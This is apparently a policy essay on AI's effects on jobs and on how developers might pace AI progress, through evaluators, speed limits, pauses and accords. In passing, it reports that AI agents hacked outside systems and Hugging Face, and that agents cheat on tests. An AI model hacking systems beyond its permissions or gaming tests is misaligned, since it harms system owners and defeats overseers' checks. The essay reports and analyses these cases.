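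Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

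Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay has hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. The fall in employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This makes AI a more plausible cause, since it is hard to see why higher interest rates would affect these two groups of occupations so differently.

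Other explanations are still possible. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. They argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic, and about 13 of the roughly 30 points they have since lost relative to other occupations only reverse that gain.

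Some researchers blame remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Adjusting for remote work makes little difference in the payroll data. But Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI.

The sample is probably the weakest point, because it has too many large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data. It was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that could be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI is probably one cause, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains.

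### Why national figures look calmer

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly checks whether AI is changing the American labour market as a whole. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 14 analysis found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. An earlier study by the lab, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

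Both this and the payroll result can be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 per cent shortfall among these exposed young workers is about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which a national survey could easily miss.

Two studies of recent graduates seem to conflict more directly. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey and finds no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed did not change the result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the most exposed subjects start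 with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower.

The difference may come from what each study measures. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, but earns less than expected. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors. Because of such moves, pay in the payroll study can also hold steady within each occupation while some young people end up in worse-paid ones. The Census paper also concentrates on the most exposed degree subjects, while Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates.

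*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of this. The 1.5 million figure is based on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019.

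None of this amounts to mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's own head economist, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he did not see a significant impact on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June. The evidence so far gives much stronger grounds for concern about how people start their careers than for emergency restraint on AI.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

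Present data may be of little use for predicting later years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out how different rates of AI progress and adoption would affect the United States. They divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others, and assume that AI directly affects only the first group.

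| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Effect on jobs | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | Cognitive employment 4% lower | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

They give no probabilities for the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers lead to roughly the "substantial" scenario, but this only shows what the public expects. The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so today's figures fit all of them. Korinek thinks the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

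In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The American labour share had been declining since about 2000, well before generative AI, so a small further fall would not show that AI was responsible. A fall of 15 points within a few years would be stronger evidence. If the economy produced 100 without AI, workers would receive 60. With AI it produces 132, and workers receive 45 per cent of that, or about 59. Workers as a group therefore earn almost the same as they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive the whole gain.

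In the model, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34 per cent higher because the economy still needs workers such as electricians. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the model leaves out advances in robotics and assumes that an office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model also leaves out financial crises and the fall in consumer spending that normally follows large job losses.

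### Why lost income is not the same as pollution

Even the extreme scenario would not by itself show that AI is advancing too fast. Suppose a translator charges $50 for a document and could earn $30 from other work in the same time. An AI system now does the job for $10. The client saves $40 and the translator loses $20, so the client could compensate the translator in full and still be $20 better off.

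Economists call a translator's loss of income to AI a pecuniary externality because it works only through prices, and the lost income is part of what the client saves. Factory smoke is different because when it damages people's lungs, nobody gains what they lose. If every loss of income to a cheaper competitor justified restraint, nobody could open a shop that took customers from an existing one. On this argument, job losses may justify compensating people but not holding back the technology.

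The objection holds only if two conditions are met. One is that the translator has other work to do. If there is none, and the translator places no value on the free time, the translator loses $50 while the client saves only $40, so together they are worse off. The translator could keep the job by charging $9, but wages seldom fall that far or that fast. Very rapid displacement can therefore cause a net loss as well as hurt the workers displaced.

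The other condition is that someone actually pays the compensation. If an efficient change leaves translators poor, critics can still object that it is unfair, without showing any market failure. But they need to explain why slowing AI would be a better answer than paying the translators.

### Three ways companies could automate too much

Economists have found several cases in which firms automate faster than is efficient. In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi study displaced workers who need time to change jobs and cannot borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Suppose a worker loses $20,000 a year for two years while retraining, then earns $10,000 a year more for a decade. The later gains exceed the losses, but the worker still has to pay rent while retraining, and without a loan may have to drop the course and take the first bad job available.

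A firm deciding when to automate weighs costs now against savings later at the market rate of interest. It ignores that a dollar today is worth far more to the worker it displaces than that rate implies. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government which can't fully protect such workers should slow automation during the transition, even if it cares no more about workers than about owners. Better loans or insurance for workers would weaken the argument. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out in *The AI Layoff Trap* that the problem would arise even with only one firm in the economy. Firms therefore have no shared interest in solving it, and little reason to reach an agreement.

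Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) considers how a government should tax a new technology when it can't compensate exactly the people whom the technology harms. A government that taxes income can't tell a translator who lost clients to AI from one who chose to work less. A tax on the technology can help by raising demand for the workers whom the technology replaces, which raises their pay. A small tax wastes little, because the machines it discourages were barely worth buying, but a large one wastes much more. Costinot and Werning show that the best rate may even fall as automation deepens and inequality grows.

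This reasoning applies less well to AI than to factory robots. The tax is meant to help people on low incomes, but the occupations most exposed to AI, such as law and programming, pay more than average. Protecting them with a tax might therefore do little for equality.

Of these mechanisms, only the one that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe is a collective-action problem among firms. Workers are also customers, so a worker who is replaced spends less. The firm that replaced the worker keeps the whole saving, but other firms lose most of that spending.

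In the paper's illustrative example, a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so automating it saves 70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each lost job reduces the industry's sales by 35. If there are seven firms, only 5 of that loss falls on the firm that cut the job. Each further task is harder to automate, and a firm stops when automating another would no longer increase its profit. Each firm therefore automates 65 per cent of its tasks, but all seven would earn more if each stopped at 35 per cent.

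Knowing this does not help them, because automating 65 per cent is best for each firm whatever the others do. If six of the seven agreed to act together, they would choose 40 per cent, but each would gain by leaving the agreement, and firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated. A tax of 30 on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose, would bring all seven down to 35 per cent. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change how much they automate, because neither affects the gain from automating one more task.

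The result depends heavily on how owners spend their profits and what displaced workers go on to earn. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend some, excess automation shrinks. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that they measure welfare in money, and so understate how much consumers benefit when AI makes more goods at lower prices.

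A central bank might be able to prevent much of the damage. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI could depress spending by moving income away from workers, who spend a larger share of it. They find that expansionary monetary policy, such as cutting interest rates, can turn the slump into a boom, although AI makes the choice between inflation and unemployment harder in the short run. The layoff trap therefore justifies watching consumer spending, but not yet slowing AI.

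### Who sets the speed of displacement

The firms in all three models are employers that adopt AI, not the developers that sell it. Within the limits of what developers build, employers decide how quickly AI replaces people. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek says that if AI can do amazing things "but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact.

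Employers could keep replacing workers for years using models they can already buy. Anthropic designed its framework for the effects of AI that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within about a year, so much of the disruption it plans for could happen even if every developer stopped training new models.

Slowing AI progress would not remove the layoff trap either. Suppose a slowdown meant that AI saved 60 per task instead of 70. The seven firms would automate less, 55 per cent of their tasks, but the best level for them would also fall, to 25 per cent, so they would still automate 30 points too much. Slowing progress would narrow the gap if that progress lets AI produce more per task than a person, because it gives each firm a reason to automate to take customers from the others.

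Developers could get the seven firms down to 35 per cent in one way, by agreeing to raise the price of AI by 30 per task. This would discourage employers from using it exactly as the tax does. But the developers would keep the money, and agreements between competitors to raise prices or restrict output are the kind that competition law is most likely to forbid.

A single developer can influence displacement through what it builds and how it sells it. Amodei writes that Anthropic encourages customers to do more with their existing staff and not only to cut costs. The payroll data give this some support, since employment has held up where people use AI to assist them. But a customer that wants to cut its wage bill can find another supplier, so the developer's influence is modest at best.

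### Taxes, insurance and income support compared with pacing

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost income when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. If their pay falls from $60,000 a year to $40,000, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay them $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes get people back to work and roughly pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

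Wage insurance goes directly to people who lose income, and it eases two of the problems above by reducing their need to borrow while changing jobs and keeping up their spending. In the seven-firm example, if displaced workers recovered 60 per cent of their income instead of 30, the excess automation would fall from 30 points to about 17. Extending unemployment insurance works similarly and is quicker to set up, because the system already exists.

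These measures replace income better than they replace work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment. He would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Unlike a cash payment, a tight labour market also gives workers the power to demand better pay.

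Pacing has one advantage over all of these, which is that it keeps people in their current jobs and does not rely on a legislature to compensate them afterwards. The case for it is stronger the more one doubts that governments will pay. But a general slowdown delays the benefits of AI along with the job losses. Amodei expects medicine to be AI's biggest humanitarian benefit, including treatments for diseases that have never had one. If a slowdown delays a new drug by a year, and that drug would save 10,000 lives a year, then 10,000 people die who would have lived, and most of them never had a job that AI threatened.

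A slowdown would also reduce the money available to compensate workers. In the extreme scenario, owners of capital gain about 33% of what the economy would have produced without AI. A 20% tax on this gain would raise more than 10% of what workers would have earned without AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR that with such growth, "Policymakers should get ready to spend." Collecting this much would be hard if companies could move their profits abroad, but that is a stronger reason for governments to cooperate on tax than for developers to slow research.

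Anthropic's framework ties policies to the unemployment rate, and in present conditions Anthropic does not call on developers to slow AI to protect jobs. At around 5 per cent unemployment, it recommends preparation, including wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for companies that retrain staff instead of dismissing them. At around 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically. If disruption at that level exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, it would also support government regulation and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement". Such measures would have to apply to every firm in the field. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment across the economy reaches nearly 12 per cent in 2030.

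This is a sensible order, but unemployment may be slow to reflect disruption. Firms have so far cut hiring more than staff, and many young people who miss out on one job take a worse one. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labour force participation and the labour share. A trigger based on the hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI would probably have been met already, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

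### Sharing data, giving notice and pledging profits

Developers could do several useful things together without slowing anything down, and the easiest is to share data on how people use their models. Anthropic already publishes such figures in its Economic Index, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to distinguish occupations where AI replaces work from those where it assists. But Claude's users are not typical of all AI users, and Anthropic itself says that one company's data is incomplete. If the large developers reported the same categories of use at the same intervals, researchers could see whether a pattern held across the industry.

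Unlike an agreement on pacing, usage data are worth having even if some developers do not take part. The data do not show whether a customer hired fewer people after using AI, so governments would have to combine them with payroll and tax records. The companies would also have to protect their users' privacy and report totals without revealing their business plans to one another.

Advance notice is harder to design. Developers could tell labour departments some months ahead which tasks they expect a new model to do reliably, so that colleges and job centres could plan. The forecasts might well be wrong, since even a very capable model has little effect on jobs until employers reorganise work around it. Employers' plans would be more informative. American law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but it does not require a company to report that it has stopped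 recruiting graduates. A duty to report large cuts in entry-level hiring would fit the present evidence better, and it would apply to employers, not developers.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 to address the concentration of wealth. A company that signed it would promise to give away part of any profits that were enormous compared with the world economy. In their illustration, the company would give 1 per cent of annual profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion in a year would give away $209 billion, and one that earned $100 billion would give nothing.

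Such a pledge costs a company nothing unless it becomes extraordinarily rich. If all the leading developers signed, none would be at a disadvantage with investors. But the money might arrive long after the job losses, or not at all. If developers compete hard on price, their customers receive most of the gain, and no developer earns a windfall however many people lose their jobs.

Anthropic's framework has an alternative that starts sooner. It would extend the investment accounts that the US government now opens for newborn children, first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations and eventually to everyone of working age. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts. Anthropic admits that they would grow too slowly to compensate workers who lose their jobs soon. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar proposal in 2021 for a national fund that would pay every adult. Large companies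 would contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, and the government would also tax land.

OpenAI also made a profit pledge in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. That stake may end up worth more than the original promise, but the change shows that a company can renegotiate a voluntary pledge as the profits come closer. Altman's 2021 proposal would be harder to escape because it was for a tax.

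## What developers can agree to do

Developers can agree to anything from sending an email about a suspicious user to stopping training completely. The table lists the least restrictive agreements first.

| Agreement | What each company promises | How a breach comes to light | What can follow | Harm it addresses best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | To warn others about dangerous users, jailbreaks and incidents | Seldom, unless a hidden incident becomes public | The others stop sharing | Biological misuse |
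| Common tests | To run the same tests and report the results | An outsider repeats the tests | Bad publicity | Biological misuse |
| Minimum safeguards | Not to release a model below an agreed standard | Outsiders attack the released model | A penalty, if the agreement has one | Biological misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | To give outsiders employee-like access | The evaluators report that the company shut them out | Rivals stop trusting its other promises | Surprises that alarm other governments |
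| Conditional promises | To slow down if rivals do | Evaluators check each company | The rivals speed up again | Whichever harm the promise covers |
| Limits on the rate of progress | To wait, or cap computing, between models | Records of computing and of how staff use new models | Rivals speed up, or a regulator steps in | Great-power instability, if foreign rivals take part |
| Pauses | To stop training or releasing more capable models | Chip and electricity use, evaluators, whistleblowers | Rivals resume, or a regulator steps in | New biological capabilities, and great-power instability if foreign rivals take part |

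None of these does much about job losses, since employers could keep automating with the models they already have.

The more an agreement restrains companies, the more they can gain by cheating. A company that keeps a new jailbreak to itself gains almost nothing, while one that trains in secret during a pause could end up months ahead. To deter cheating, a penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If secret training is worth $1 billion, the penalty must be over $2 billion if evaluators would catch it half the time, and over $10 billion if they would catch it one time in ten. Bad publicity may be enough to keep companies sharing jailbreaks, but probably not to keep them from training during a pause.

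Developers have made the most progress on the least demanding agreements, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It funds safety research, writes guidance and runs the agreement under which members exchange warnings, including warnings about biological risks. But it does not inspect its members, and its guidance is not binding.

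### A 2023 plan for pausing together

A detailed early plan for a joint pause came in 2023 from two GovAI researchers, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
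3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. Since a company can't restrict access to a model once it has published the weights, Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models at all.

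A joint pause gives companies more reason to test thoroughly for danger. A company that has to stop alone when it finds a problem can fall behind its rivals, but it keeps its position if they stop too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ mainly in what makes a company pause. In the loosest, the only pressure comes from the public. Developers could instead agree with each other to pause, and if the agreement were legally binding, a company that broke it might face a claim for breach of contract. They could also all hire the same auditor, who would have the right to tell the other developers when one company's model fails. Or a law could require the tests and the pauses. To catch a company that skips its tests, Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes, or an outside body that can read documents and interview staff.

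The plan does not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. Claude Opus 4 is an example of how difficult it is to do both. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help novices build a weapon. If that uncertainty had counted as a failure, OpenAI and Google would have had to stop work on similar models because of a capability that a large laboratory trial later failed to confirm. Developers would have waited for the trial if the plan had required proof, and newer models were on sale by then.

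The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts might have agreed much less about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

The plan suits biological misuse because testers can check a model for a specific capability. It is much harder to imagine a test for geopolitical or economic risks, such as whether a model would alarm the Chinese government or put translators out of work.

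### Outsiders with employee-like access

If companies promise to slow down, someone has to see what they do before they release a model. For this reason Amodei made embedded evaluators the first of the three steps in September's plan. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and processes. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. The other two steps, coordination among democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, need other parties to agree, and Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

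Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) identifies this as the most important admission in Amodei's essay.

Anthropic has carried out this step faster than any other part of the plan. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and on October 15 it said METR had begun work with employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. SecureBio is also an evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in the summer.

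METR published its first results on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. By late November, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR's review shows that evaluators can publicly disagree with their host, though METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

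Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic has no veto, but it may redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, since publishing one company's methods would speed up the race. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted evidence. This may be enough for an agreement on pacing, because rivals need to know whether a company kept its promise, and an evaluator can tell them that without revealing the company's research.

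They also have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, no evaluator would risk losing a client by criticising it.

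Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But access doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR and Accenture lack the legal powers that bank supervisors have.

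### Five principles and a six-week delay

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress make much of this compulsory. The law would have five elements:

- Risk assessment: companies would assess the dangers each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or other outsiders would test models.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have them.
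- A speed limit: for 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models.
- Pacing: agencies could block training or release if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards.

Legislation would also bind developers that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with the law.

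The speed limit, the most unusual of the five, slows a company more when the new model is much better than the old one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, a company that must keep using the old model for 90 days loses about two weeks of progress at the speed the new model would allow. If the old model makes research twice as fast and the new one makes it ten times as fast, the company loses 72 days. The rule therefore delays companies little while models improve gradually, and much more after a sudden jump, when researchers most need time to study the new model.

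An agreement to limit the use of a new model for research on the next one would be hard to enforce without an evaluator inside the company. If an engineer uses the new model to fix a fault in training software, that might count as maintenance or as research on the next model. The evaluator would have to look at what staff asked the model to do and decide case by case.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version voluntarily, which Amodei calls an experiment that may grow longer. The company has also slowed down in other ways. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the main ones:

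- Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready.
- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others.

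The classifiers directly address biological misuse, and better security makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a model, but neither affects jobs.

These steps are evidence that a company can slow down alone. Anthropic acted without a matching promise from its rivals, in the month it first sold shares to the public. Its shares were up about 8 per cent early on the day of the announcement, so there was no obvious sign that investors objected, although share prices move for many reasons. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

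However, Anthropic loses less than six weeks of progress to the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, though far from all. Outsiders also can't easily tell a delay for safety from one the company would have needed anyway, though evaluators could check. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but wants a law that makes everyone wait at least 60, probably in part because of what it thinks it would lose to competitors by waiting longer alone.

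One company's example may also influence its rivals for the worse. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but argues that a company that stays at the front to set a good example also encourages others to race. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before the November essay appeared. That was before Anthropic announced its delay, so it doesn't show how Google will respond to the delay.

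### A letter, a proposed body and an accord

State lawmakers had asked for a joint agreement before Amodei did. On September 3, five sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developers negotiate the framework together and that outsiders verify it. The lawmakers think AI is advancing faster than governments can act, so this is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't want it to replace legislation.

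The lawmakers' statement is a page long and leaves the developers to decide what to limit and what happens to a company that breaks the agreement. The lawmakers want the companies to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities, but there is no accepted way to measure progress on safety or capabilities. As reasons, they cite agents that cheat on tests and hack companies. Like the employees' statement in July, the lawmakers' statement gives little support to restraint on biological, geopolitical or economic grounds.

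By mid-September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly in private talks about a new industry body that could have become such a framework. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the body would set common safety standards and might set checkpoints that models have to pass as they become more powerful. The Frontier Model Forum already gives these companies a place to meet and write guidance, so a new body would add most if it could inspect its members and act against any that failed.

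What the companies signed two weeks later was much weaker. On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train frontier models for four layers of control:

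1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

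The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord requires companies to have controls but sets no standard for them, so a developer could choose a low standard, meet it and pass every audit. The fourth layer would still help, because executives would find it harder to suppress internal safety warnings if independent directors and an outside auditor also received them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

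It is hard to attribute what has happened since to the accord. Anthropic cites it when explaining METR's access, but had already promised to bring in evaluators more than two weeks before it signed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also already expanding its work with outside evaluators, and describes doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. There would be stronger evidence of the accord's effect if Meta and xAI, which had emphasized outside evaluation less, gave evaluators the same access and let them publish. Of the three harms, the accord covers only biological misuse.

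### Promises that depend on what others do

A company that won't slow down alone can promise to slow down if others do, as Anthropic did in June. In an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, the players need to hear this promise from each other.

Such promises can also have no effect. If three companies each promise to slow down once the other two have done so, all three may be sincere and still never slow down. They can avoid this by making the promises take effect at the same time. Some American states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, but only once enough states have joined to decide the election. Until then no state changes how it awards its votes, so none gives anything up by joining early. Developers could likewise agree to limit their training runs from the day an evaluator confirms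 that every company on a list has signed and is ready for inspection.

A vague condition can be as useless as a circular one. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI itself decides which projects qualify, and it has not stopped competing with any.

Company safety policies also contain conditions that let a company do less if others do less. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the decision publicly, and it would have to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic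 rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. The new version contains a narrower promise to delay, which depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of other developers.

A serious argument for these exceptions is that a careful company's safeguards turn away customers without stopping attackers who can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. This holds only if the competitor's model is about as capable. If it is far less capable, relaxing the careful company's safeguards would do real damage by giving attackers help they couldn't get from the competitor.

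An exception that lets one company relax its safeguards can also lead others to do the same. Suppose four companies block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 60 per cent. If each careful company may drop to just above the least careful one, all five could end up near 60 per cent, although four would have preferred to stay at 95. The exception would be much harder to abuse if it applied only after an outside body had confirmed that a company's safeguards no longer made a difference.

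Outsiders can judge a conditional promise by how precisely it states which companies must comply, who decides whether they have, and what the company making the promise will do in the meantime. Anthropic's June promise was vague on the first two, partly because no verification system existed. Its delay in November is better evidence that it would join a collective slowdown, because a company that only wanted its rivals to stop would have had no reason to slow down first at its own expense.

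### Asilomar

Scientists have paused dangerous research by agreement before. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments now needed more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

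The biologists' voluntary moratorium is an encouraging precedent for a pause. It covered only certain experiments and ended after seven months with rules that let the work continue. But the biologists had much less to gain from cheating than AI developers do. Most worked at universities and wanted to publish, and they could hardly publish a forbidden experiment without admitting to it. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw its grants. AI developers can use an advance secretly for months and then earn money by releasing it.

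Compliance was less reliable once laboratories were racing towards a valuable product. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, had used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

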